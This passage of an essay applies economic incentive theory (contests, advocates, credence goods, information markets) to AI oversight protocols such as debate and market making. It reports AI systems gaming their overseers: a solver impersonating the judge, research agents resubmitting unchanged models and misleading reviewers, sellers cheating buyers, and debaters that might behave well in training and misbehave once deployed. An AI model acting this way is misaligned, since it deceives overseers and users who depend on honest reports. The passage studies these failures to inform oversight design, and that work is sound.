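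Agarwal and colleagues extend their theory to judges that make mistakes. In the earlier example, a caught bluff leaves the solver 4 points worse off than honest work, and every bluff gains it 1 extra point, so inspecting more than 25% of proofs deters bluffing. Now suppose the judge condemns 80% of bad proofs and 30% of good ones, and that 10% of honest attempts turn out bad and 10% of bluffs turn out good. The deterrent is multiplied by (1 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.4, so the auditor must inspect more than 62.5% of proofs. If the judge instead condemns 60% of bad proofs and 40% of good ones, the factor is 0.16, and even inspecting every proof doesn't deter bluffing unless the designer raises the 4-point gap to more than 6.25.

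They also propose a way to keep the auditor from staying silent. The judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest, and both models can lose points for an error found in the sample. The sample also lets the designer estimate how well the whole system is doing. If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers, each answer in that sample counts 20 times, which makes the estimate unbiased but noisy.

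But this estimates what the judge believes. Random review won't expose a mistake the judge always makes, and the controller will favour whichever reward table gets the solver to exploit that mistake most successfully.

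## Incentives to gather evidence and find better methods

Training mostly changed how often the models used abilities they already had, but sometimes a model found a new method. Nobody taught the solver to impersonate the judge, and the rewards made that method spread. A better way to check a lemma could spread in the same way if the rules rewarded it.

### What the incentive to improve measures

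A critic might find the broken lemma in 40% of bad proofs and, with some effort, could learn to find it in 60%. A test of judge accuracy measures how often the verdict is right with the critic at 40%. The agent score difference compares the same critic's rewards for telling the truth and for lying. The incentive to improve is the extra reward the critic would get at 60%.

Rules can reward honesty without giving an incentive to improve. Suppose the designer gives the critic 1 point for an honest report, whether or not it found an error, and nothing for an invented fault. The critic has a reason to be honest, but it still earns 1 point if it finds 50% more errors. If the designer instead gives 1 point for every objection the judge accepts, the critic gains from finding more errors, but also from inventing objections that the judge can't tell from real ones.

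For an AI model, "effort" means different things within one dispute and over a training run. Within a dispute, the model can use more of its computing budget to search the proof. Over a training run, its methods can improve without anyone deciding to put in effort. The model tries something unusual by chance, wins, and training makes that behavior more common, though the model loses reward on the attempts that fail. Training can therefore find a method whose first clumsy version already wins a few more disputes, but it may never find one that takes a hundred unrewarded steps to develop, however large the final reward.

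### Static and dynamic efficiency

Economists call an arrangement statically efficient when it makes the best use of the methods people already have, and dynamically efficient when it leads them to develop better ones. A test of judge accuracy with fixed participants measures something close to static efficiency.

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) complained that economists had studied competition under assumptions that would make it pointless. Their "perfect competition" starts from a state in which everybody already knows the relevant facts, so competing would reveal nothing new. People hold a race, an examination or a poetry contest because they don't know who will win. Hayek likewise saw markets as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused.

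He concluded that observers can test whether competition finds the facts only when they already know them, which makes the result of little interest. Otherwise, they can't tell how many facts competition missed. In the standard debate experiment, the experimenter holds the answer key and hides the story from the judge, so the experiment measures how well debate conveys an answer that somebody already has.

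Hayek's conclusion seems too pessimistic for oversight. An experimenter can plant a new kind of error in a set of proofs without telling the participants, then measure how many rounds they take to find a way to detect it. The participants still have to discover a method, even though the experimenter already knows the answers. They might not do as well with errors that nobody planted.

A more serious objection is that competitors may discover the wrong things. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), a reappraisal of Hayek, argues that competition in innovation is ambiguous because its consequences are inherently unpredictable. Similarly, one participant in a debate can discover a better way to test lemmas while another discovers a better way to impersonate the judge.

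Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why static and dynamic efficiency conflict. Copying a discovery costs almost nothing, so society benefits most from it when everyone can use it for free. But then the inventor earns nothing and has no reason to do the research. A patent rewards the inventor by keeping some people from using the discovery.

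This conflict is milder in AI training. If two debaters are copies of one model, a method that one discovers soon reaches the other. This might discourage a human inventor, but training doesn't require a lasting advantage, because it reinforces a response that scored better than the alternatives at the time. The designer can then copy the improved model freely. But once every response uses the method, comparing responses no longer rewards it.

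Arrow also compared the rewards for invention under monopoly and under competition. Suppose buyers want 100 − *p* units of a good at price *p*, and an invention lowers the cost of making each unit from 60 to 50. A monopolist's profit rises from 400 to 625, a gain of 225. In a competitive industry, producers sell 40 units at cost, and an outside inventor can charge them a royalty of 10 per unit, which brings in 400. The monopolist gains less because part of the new profit replaces profit it was already making. Even the outside inventor earns less than the 450 that buyers would gain if anyone could use the invention for free.

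Something similar could happen in consultancy. A consultant that the judge already believes 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from a better method, while a debater that wins half its debates can gain up to 50. Debate may therefore give a stronger incentive to look for new methods, even if both protocols have the same accuracy today. However, a debater's extra wins are its opponent's losses, while the inventor's royalty comes from a real cost saving.

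### When a new method pays

A participant gains from developing a method when

Δ*p* × *V* > *k*,

where Δ*p* is the amount the method adds to its chance of winning, *V* is the prize and *k* is the cost of developing the method. If the method works in *n* disputes, the left side is multiplied by *n*.

Suppose a win is worth 10 points. Developing a faster way to locate broken lemmas takes resources worth 60 points and raises the chance of winning each dispute by 5 percentage points, which earns an average of 0.5 points per dispute. Building a stock of technical-sounding objections takes resources worth 6 points and raises the chance by 3 percentage points, which earns an average of 0.3. Over 1,000 disputes, the lemma method gains a net 440 points and the objections gain 294. Over 100 disputes, the lemma method loses 10 points and the objections gain 24. Skill at misleading the judge may therefore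 be favored simply because it takes fewer resources to acquire.

Rules can make truth-finding worthwhile and still reward misleading the judge more, so a designer should ask which of the two skills the rules reward more for the next unit of effort.

Whether participants gain more from finding errors or from sounding convincing depends heavily on how much the judge can check. Suppose the judge settles a share *s* of disputes by checking a step and the rest by impression. Suppose also that an extra day spent on finding errors adds 2 percentage points to a participant's chance of winning a checked dispute, while an extra day spent on sounding convincing adds 6 points in an unchecked one. Finding errors then improves the overall chance of winning more if 2*s* > 6(1 − *s*), which requires *s* to be above 75%. A judge who checks 60% of disputes could be quite accurate today and still give participants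 more reason to work on sounding convincing. Better checking tools that raised the share to 80% would reverse the incentive.

The rule for choosing sides also affects incentives. The judge believed the participant with probability 0.8 when it told the truth and 0.6 when it lied. The table shows how much this participant would gain from becoming more convincing if its reward were that probability.

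| Improvement | Gain if the participant picks its side | Gain if a coin toss picks its side |
|---|---|---|
| Honest argument, from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Bluff, from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bluff, from 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A participant that can choose the honest side gains nothing from bluffing slightly better. But when sides are assigned at random, every small improvement in bluffing is rewarded as much as the same improvement in honest argument. Most debate experiments assigned sides at random. Letting the participant choose gives less protection on questions where it doesn't know the truth, because it may have no honest case to make. It also gives no protection against a sudden large improvement in bluffing.

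The training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues fit this pattern. The solver, which could choose its answer, became more accurate, while the critic, which could gain only by objecting, learned to quibble.

### When rivals' efforts cancel out

Contest theory in economics studies competitors who spend effort to win a prize. In one standard model, two rivals spend *x* and *y*, and the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If the prize is worth *V*, each rival spends *V*/4 in equilibrium. Each wins half the time, just as it would if both spent equally little. Doubling the prize doubles the spending but leaves each rival's chance of winning the same.

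Suppose one side in a debate is arguing for the truth, and each unit of its effort counts for θ units of the other side's because true claims are easier to support. If the honest side exerts effort *x* and the other side exerts *y*, the honest side wins with probability θ*x*/(θ*x* + *y*). Both sides still exert the same effort in equilibrium, so this probability is θ/(θ + 1), or 75% at θ = 3. Larger rewards therefore make both debaters argue more without making the debate more accurate.

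Accuracy rises only with θ. A method for finding broken lemmas raises θ because it helps an honest critic of a bad proof show the judge a checkable error, but doesn't help a dishonest critic of a good proof. If θ rises from 3 to 6, the honest side's win rate rises to about 86%. A more fluent style helps both sides and leaves θ unchanged. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which suggests that their extra skill raised θ on that task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found a much smaller effect on other tasks, suggesting that most of the extra skill there cancelled out between the two sides.

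When a model debates copies of itself, it wins half its debates whether the honest side wins 75% of them or 86%, so we can't use its win rate to measure how often the honest side wins.

The formula is only one way to describe a judge. A judge who starts with no information may learn a lot from the first argument on each side and little from the rest, in which case some effort is useful and anything beyond that is wasted. That would fit the finding that judges who saw only the opening statements nearly always gave the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate.

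The judge's criteria also affect where competitors put their effort. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, the economist C. J. Hitch described how the US Army Air Corps bought aircraft before the Second World War. Companies built prototypes with their own money, pilots flew them at Dayton, and the winner got a production contract, while the losers lost what they had invested. By the time Hitch was writing, development had become so expensive that companies competed with drawings and estimates instead. The companies tended to be optimistic about performance, cost and delivery dates, and the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic proposals. Hitch thought the resulting specifications were sometimes unrealistic enough to cause long delays.

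Companies competed under both arrangements, but a company could win the later contest by writing a more optimistic estimate. An oversight protocol has the same weakness if it rewards a participant for describing a promising way to check proofs. Rewarding the participant for the errors the method finds is closer to testing a prototype in flight, though the participant then gets no reward for work on methods that fail.

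### One investigator or two advocates

Finding evidence takes effort even when the methods for finding it are well known. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked when a decision-maker should employ advocates for opposing causes instead of one neutral investigator.

Their model can be adapted to the 400-page proof. The judge can accept the proof, reject it, or send it to a slow panel of human experts. Favourable evidence might be an independent derivation of the key lemma. Unfavourable evidence might be a numerical test that seems to contradict one of the proof's consequences. The judge accepts the proof after seeing only favourable evidence, rejects it after seeing only unfavourable evidence, and sends it to the panel after seeing both kinds or neither.

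Each search costs 1 point and succeeds with probability *x*, independently of the other search. The designer can base pay only on the judge's decision and can't impose fines. For now, suppose participants always show the judge whatever they find.

A single investigator must be rewarded for a clear decision, or it wouldn't search at all. If it searches one side, it gets a clear decision with probability *x*. If it searches both, it gets one only if exactly one search succeeds, which happens with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The second search therefore adds *x*(1 − 2*x*) to its chance of a reward.

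| Chance that a search succeeds | Clear decision after one search | Clear decision after two | Reward the investigator needs to search both sides | Reward each advocate needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 40% | 48% | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | No reward is enough | 4.2 |

Once searches succeed at least half the time, the second search is more likely to undo a clear decision than to produce one. The judge calls the panel both when the evidence conflicts and when there is none, so paying the investigator whenever the judge calls the panel would also reward doing nothing. If pay depends only on the decision, an investigator who searches thoroughly and finds conflicting evidence earns the same as one who doesn't search.

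If the investigator sees its first result before deciding on the second search, the problem arises at any value of *x*. Once it has found a reason to reject the proof, it can only lose by looking for a reason to accept it.

Using two advocates avoids the problem. One earns a reward only if the judge accepts the proof, and the other only if the judge rejects it. When both search, each wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*), and an advocate that doesn't search never wins. A reward of 1/(*x*(1 − *x*)) therefore covers the cost of the search at any *x* between 0 and 1. Neither advocate wins when the evidence conflicts, but an advocate can't avoid losing by searching less, because each searches only its own side.

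The designer also awards fewer points to two advocates than to one investigator. At *x* = 40%, the investigator receives an average of 6 points for 2 points' worth of work, whereas the two advocates together receive 2. This saving hardly matters in AI training, because reward points are free to issue. The result at 60% matters more, because no number of points would get the investigator to search both sides.

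Now suppose that participants can hide evidence but still can't forge it. With *x* at 60%, the investigator becomes willing to search both sides, because two searches give it an 84% chance of finding at least one piece of evidence to show the judge. But in 36% of cases it finds evidence on both sides and shows the judge only one piece. The judge then accepts or rejects a proof that should have gone to the panel.

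Advocates hide evidence too. If the advocate for the proof finds a failed numerical test, it will keep quiet. The judge hears of the test only if the other advocate also finds it, which happens 60% of the time. An advocate is therefore dangerous when it knows of evidence that its opponent can't find, particularly if the advocate wrote the proof and the opponent is a weaker model.

The designer could also pay for the evidence itself. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as the decision, and finds that partisan agents are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones. Dur and Swank's *Producing and Manipulating Information* (2001) likewise finds that a policymaker may prefer an adviser with a stake in the outcome to a profit-maximising consultant. Paying for evidence gives a single investigator a reason to search both sides and show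 everything, if the judge can recognise evidence. The AI auditor in *Veritas* reported 723 faults, of which 158 survived an attempt to refute them, so rewarding it for each report would mostly have rewarded false alarms.

In the advocates' model, assigning sides leads advocates to search for evidence on both sides of a question, a benefit that the earlier table on bluffing leaves out. But assigning sides also rewards every small improvement in bluffing, and Dewatripont and Tirole's result depends on evidence that nobody can forge. The harder it is for the judge to recognise a forgery, the more effort advocates will put into bluffing instead of searching.

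### Two protocols over ten rounds

An invented example shows how much the incentive to improve can matter. Each round has some training, then 100 new proofs to judge. Under Protocol A, the judge gets 12 proofs wrong in every round because nothing rewards participants for finding better methods. Protocol B starts with 20 wrong verdicts, but its participants keep finding better ways to check lemmas, and the number falls by 15% each round.

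Protocol B makes fewer errors per round than A from round five, when it makes 10.4 to A's 12. Because of its poor start, its total stays higher until round nine. B has made 97 errors to A's 96 after eight rounds, and 102 to A's 108 after nine. If both protocols continued indefinitely, B's total would never exceed 134, while A's would grow by 12 each round.

If B's participants instead became better at misleading the judge and its errors rose by 15% a round, it would reach 35 errors by round five, but a first-round test would already have ruled it out. Protocol C is more dangerous because it starts with only 8 errors, which then rise by 15% each round.

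| Round | Protocol A | Protocol B | Protocol C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 12 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 12 | 4.6 | 28.1 |

In a first-round test, protocol C ranks first, A second and B third. By round five the order is reversed, and after seven rounds C has made more errors in total than A.

Real participants may get better at checking and bluffing at the same time. If better checking removes 15% of B's errors each round and better bluffing adds 10% to those that remain, B's errors fall by 6.5% a round, and B overtakes A in round nine instead of round five. If bluffing adds more than about 17.6%, B's errors increase.

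Protocol A can still be the right choice. If each round matters 20% less to the designer than the one before, B's later gains never make up for its early errors. The same is true if the designer replaces the participants every eight rounds and the new ones have to rediscover everything. A single catastrophic error in round one might outweigh any later improvement. A steady 15% improvement is also an optimistic assumption, since the easiest discoveries usually come first.

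Experimenters can measure improvement separately from present skill. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes EdgeBench, a benchmark that ByteDance introduced in July 2026. EdgeBench uses tasks on which older and newer AI agents do about equally well on the first attempt, then measures how quickly each agent improves. ByteDance found that newer agents learn much faster. A test of oversight protocols could use the same design, starting with equally accurate protocols and comparing them after several rounds.

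### AI researchers with a score to improve

Participants can respond to an incentive to improve only if they are able to develop better methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this ability directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to mitigate ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

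Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored it on three to five benchmarks and posted the result for all five agents to see.

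Chen and colleagues designed the score to be hard to game. For each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 30% of the gap on all three benchmarks would score 30%, while one that closed 80% on two and nothing on the third would score zero. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

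On all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. Within about 60 hours, it raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%.

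For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of the value of being able to try many methods easily than of who has better ideas.

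Sharing results seems to have helped. When the five agents working on flattery could no longer read each other's findings, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run. These agents had instructions to improve a score and weren't competing for a prize, so they had no reason to keep discoveries secret. Rivals in a debate would have a reason, so designers would also have to work out how to reward them for sharing information.

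The agents also looked for shortcuts. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The investment condition explains the temptation, since resubmitting takes much less work than developing a new idea. In ten attempts the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only a lucky resubmission ever reached the top three on a leaderboard.

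Misleading the reviewer was therefore a poor strategy in this setting, at least in the cases the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a model more intent on reward might manipulate the evaluation itself. Newer models may be more inclined to do so. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

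### Choosing among methods without a score

The agents' success depended on benchmarks that showed within about an hour whether a method worked. Someone who wants a better way to check 400-page proofs may have to choose between proposals before any benchmark results exist.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make this kind of choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, one researcher was confident and scored the two at least 2 points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the confident researcher 60% of the time, and most models did no better than guessing.

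Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general benchmarks for AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on this test.

The test is small, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Researchers' preferences also may not reliably predict which proposals would succeed. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, about six minutes each. A reader commenting on the announcement of *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

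Still, some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points.

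Participants could learn to exploit a bias like this. If a designer used such a model to decide which new checking methods to reward, participants would gain more from tailoring their proposals to the question than from inventing methods that work.

AI models also seem weaker than people at writing proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research published up to 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models addressed the same problems and used the same kinds of method as the researchers, but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals were AI-written marked the AI-written ones down most on their expected chance of success.

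Expert opinion can also be wrong when nobody can measure the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-produced safety research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. The designer of Protocol B could confirm that errors were falling only by testing the protocol on proofs with known faults. If participants got better at finding those faults but also learned to hide a kind the tests didn't include, the measured error rate would fall by 15% a round, but the true rate could rise.

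## Markets in which participants bring their own methods

A designer who doesn't know in advance which checking method will work could leave the choice to a market. Sellers would look for evidence about the 400-page proof using any method they liked, and would earn more the more useful their evidence was to the judge. Hubinger's market making is a version of this with a single seller.

### Paying for arguments that move a forecast

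The basic version in *AI safety via market making* handles questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the proof is correct. A predictor forecasts the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes", and an arguer earns a reward for changing that forecast. One session might go as follows:

1. The predictor sees only the question and forecasts 0.7.
2. The arguer describes a numerical test that seems to contradict the proof. The predictor lowers its forecast to 0.3, and the arguer earns 0.4, the size of the change.
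3. The arguer points out that the test used the wrong constant. The predictor raises its forecast to 0.8, and the arguer earns 0.5.
4. No further argument changes the forecast. The judge reads everything and gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. Training then penalises the predictor for the gap between 0.8 and each of its three forecasts.

The predictor is penalized most for the forecast of 0.3, so over many sessions it learns to discount arguments that a later argument would overturn. Once it does, the faulty test no longer changes the forecast, and the arguer gains nothing by presenting it. After training, the developer discards the arguer and keeps the predictor, which should forecast 0.8 as soon as it sees the question.

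Hubinger compares the arguer to a trader who can influence the event it bets on. If a share that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and the trader knows an argument that would raise the probability to 80%, it can buy the share and then make the argument, which raises the share's value to 80 cents. The price settles only when no such argument is left, so a settled price reflects even arguments that nobody has made.

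An arguer that optimized for its total reward might release its evidence in small pieces. Hubinger therefore wants training to produce an arguer that optimizes only for the current step. Debate needs a looser version of this restriction, because a debater whose goals extended to later debates might behave well in training so that it could misbehave once deployed. Hubinger expects the stricter version to be easier to check, because an inspector would only have to detect whether a model plans over several steps, not how far ahead it plans.

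The arguer can use any method that changes the judge's mind, so it would earn a reward for finding broken lemmas in a better way, without any change to the rules. But the predictor learns to forecast the judge's belief, even when that belief is wrong.

### What the judge has to work out

A commenter on *AI safety via market making* objected that market making is harder for the judge than debate, because the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments rather than just decide which of two arguments is better.

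Suppose the question is what 1,024 numbers add up to, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, a liar who gives a false total must also give a false sum for at least one half of the list. The honest debater points to that half, the liar splits it again, and after ten splits they reach a single number that the judge can check. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe what the arguer says about half of the list, so convincing the judge would take 1,023 additions.

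One reply is to let arguments quote the predictor's own forecasts. The arguer could say that the predictor gives *x* for the first half of the list and *y* for the second, and the judge would only have to add the two. This works if the predictor is already right about shorter lists, which it should be, because the arguer could earn a reward by exposing any error there.

The reply works only if every question depends on smaller ones. Otherwise two wrong forecasts can support each other. For example, the predictor can say that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. A debater can point out a circle this short. No participant in market making has that job, though an arguer might break the circle with a different argument that the judge found more convincing.

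Some questions have no short argument that would convince a careful judge. Suppose the judge has to estimate how many of 10,000 coins landed heads, can look at only 100, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If 7,000 landed heads and the arguer shows a random 100, the judge will estimate about 5,020. A well-trained predictor would forecast 5,020 even if it had access to the true count. A judge who extrapolated from the sample would get much closer with a random 100, but would be badly wrong if the arguer showed only heads.

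### One model in both roles

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified form of market making on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. In each session, a single model played both roles. It gave a forecast with reasons, wrote an argument meant to move that forecast as far as possible, then forecast again. The session ended after ten forecasts, or sooner if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. They then compared the accuracy of the first and last answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

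The Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen model gained most consistently, by 11 to 18 points. GPT-4.1 gained at most 2.5 points and lost 1.2 on one set. OpenAI's two open-weight models each did worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers.

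No separate judge took part, so the predictor had no final belief to forecast, and no model received any training. The gains therefore come from models arguing with themselves. Some models might have improved as much by simply answering again, which would have been easy to test but was not tested. The stopping rule is also loose, since it treats forecasts of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.62 as settled even though the answer has changed from "no" to "yes". Gho and colleagues say that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they give no breakdown by model or question set.

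The experiment also assumed that both roles would act in good faith. Training the arguer would test that assumption, because an argument earns the same reward whether it moves the forecast towards the truth or away from it.

### Letting buyers choose the method

In Hubinger's proposal, the designer still decides that participants supply arguments and that one judge reads them. A more ambitious proposal lets AI systems sell any kind of information to human buyers, and uses the sellers' earnings as their training reward. Its advocates argue that if any workable method of overseeing AI systems exists, buyers will come to buy their information from that method, and sellers will learn to expect this.

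Suppose a journal has to decide whether to publish the 400-page proof. One seller offers the verdict of a debate, another a formal check of thirty key lemmas, and a third a statistical estimate based on which kinds of lemma have failed before. The journal buys whichever helps it most. If somebody invents a fourth method next year, the journal can buy that too, and the market's designer doesn't have to approve it or even know about it. Someone who sets up a debate protocol, by contrast, has to judge correctly in advance that debate works.

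This requires that buyers recognise useful information, new sellers can enter, and each seller's earnings match what it adds. A seller will then develop a new method whenever the extra earnings cover the cost.

Entry seems the easiest condition to meet, because the designer of a virtual market can remove many of the obstacles found in ordinary markets. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system built at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which AI agents bid virtual money for the chance to act. They gain or lose money according to what they contribute, and gradually develop specialised roles. A newcomer needs money to bid before it can earn any, so the designer still has to decide how much to give to untried methods.

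### Buyers who look at the price

The hardest of the three conditions to meet is that buyers recognise value. A buyer who can't check the proof may not be able to tell a careful audit from a careless one, even after paying for it. Economists call such services credence goods, and the usual examples are medical treatment and legal advice.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated these markets with GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and solving it is worth 10. A full treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either kind of problem, while a basic treatment costs 2 and solves only a small one. Only the seller can tell which kind of problem the buyer has. In one version, the buyer can see which treatment the seller carried out and pays the listed price for it.

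A buyer in that version can work out what a self-interested seller will do from its price list:

| Price of basic treatment | Price of full treatment | Seller's profit on each | What the seller does | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 and 1 | Whichever the problem needs | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 and −1 | Always basic | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 and 3 | Always full | 1 |

The second seller has the lowest prices but leaves the buyer 3 points worse off than the first. GPT-5.1 buyers mostly looked at how high the prices were and ignored what the profit margins implied, although they had correctly answered every comprehension question about the rules.

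Erlei and Meub found that when buyers and sellers met only once, most of these markets broke down because buyers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, falling prices brought buyers back, but sellers kept cheating unless their instructions told them to care about the buyers. Letting buyers identify sellers who had treated them badly had small and inconsistent effects. Sales were much more concentrated among a few sellers than in a similar experiment with people, which would make it hard for a newcomer with a better but more expensive method to compete.

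A liability rule that forced sellers to solve the problem led every buyer to enter the one-round markets. But such a rule needs someone who can establish whether the seller did so, and anyone who could check an audit of the proof could probably judge the proof as well. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer buyers may reason better about margins, but the sellers in an oversight market would also be newer.

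Sceptics reply that markets may reward things that appear good even when they aren't. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by training two eight-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, twenty simulated customers chose between them, and training reinforced the winner. In one version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

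With that version, the trained Llama model's pitches beat the untrained model's 56% of the time, and people who compared the two preferred the trained model's pitches by the same margin. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than detectable misrepresentation. For the Qwen model, that share rose from 0.91% to 1.27%, with almost no gain in sales.

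El and Zou found larger effects elsewhere. When they trained Qwen on simulated social media users, the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, but with Llama it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. These markets didn't reliably reward either falsehood or accuracy. The customers saw only the pitches and never received the product, so they couldn't find out which pitches were true.

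### Reading before paying

Buyers of information also can't judge what it is worth until they have read it, and once they have read it they no longer need to pay. Arrow described this problem, known as the buyer's inspection paradox, in his paper on invention.

An AI agent can get around the paradox because its operator can erase what it has read. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market based on this idea, called the Information Bazaar. A person gives a buying agent a question and a budget. Sellers respond with passages and prices, and the agent reads the passages, decides which to buy, and forgets the rest. It can then ask follow-up questions based on what it bought.

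Rahaman and colleagues filled the market with passages from 725 research papers and wrote questions that each had one ideal passage as an answer. They compared agents that could read the passages with agents that saw only the titles. Reading before buying raised the share of cases in which GPT-4 bought the ideal passage and nothing else by 17 percentage points. The gain was 18 points for Llama 2 and 5 for GPT-3.5. Another AI model also preferred Llama 2's answers when Llama 2 could read first.

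All three models' buying choices depended on the order in which they saw the passages, and the two weaker models sometimes paid more for a passage when a cheaper one contained the same information. The models often chose better after writing an imaginary debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who objected to overspending. A form of debate therefore often helped buyers, although the researchers introduced it and it did not emerge from the market.

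The sellers in the Bazaar could not exploit these weaknesses, because their passages came from existing papers and Rahaman and colleagues set the prices by a formula based on citations. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can find a relevant passage, but not whether they would notice a misleading one written to sell.

Erasing the agent's memory also doesn't remove everything it learned. If the agent reads an alleged counterexample to the proof and declines to buy it, its owner can infer for free that the counterexample was probably worthless. So a seller who honestly tried to refute the proof and failed would have trouble getting paid.

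### Context that the seller leaves out

Missing information can mislead even a buyer who reads everything on offer. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that fits the 400-page proof. A buyer thinks the proof has a 10% chance of containing a fatal error. A seller knows that one lemma resembles a famous mistake, which on its own would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%. The seller also knows context that would then lower the estimate to 20%.

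The buyer has to report a probability *x*, and scores ln *x* if the error exists and ln(1 − *x*) if it doesn't. When information moves the buyer's belief from 0.1 to *q*, the buyer expects to gain

*q* ln(*q*/0.1) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/0.9),

before paying for it. Suppose the seller earns whatever the buyer expects to gain.

| What the seller reveals | Buyer's belief | Seller earns | Buyer's real gain, taking the context into account |
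|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| The claim and the context | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The seller earns seven times as much by leaving out the context, although the claim alone makes the buyer's report worse than it would be with no information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use shorter expressions that equal 1.39 and 0.69, the gains if the error exists.

A sophisticated buyer might not be fooled. In the full version of the example, the context can also raise the estimate to 50%, in which case the seller would gladly reveal it. A buyer who knew that the seller had the context could therefore infer from its silence that the context was unfavourable, and would settle on 20% anyway. Withholding the context works on buyers who don't know what else there is to ask.

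Their remedy is to let the buyer's agent return to the market before it decides. The agent asks for information about the claim, and a second agent reads the offers. The second agent can ask for information about those offers, and so on down to a fixed depth. Somebody who knows the missing context can now earn money by selling it. The final decision also has to draw on everything bought. In one example, a buyer learns that legumes are toxic, that rice is unhealthy, and that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent used the fact about boiling only to decide which other facts to buy and then dropped it, the buyer would eat rice instead of boiled legumes.

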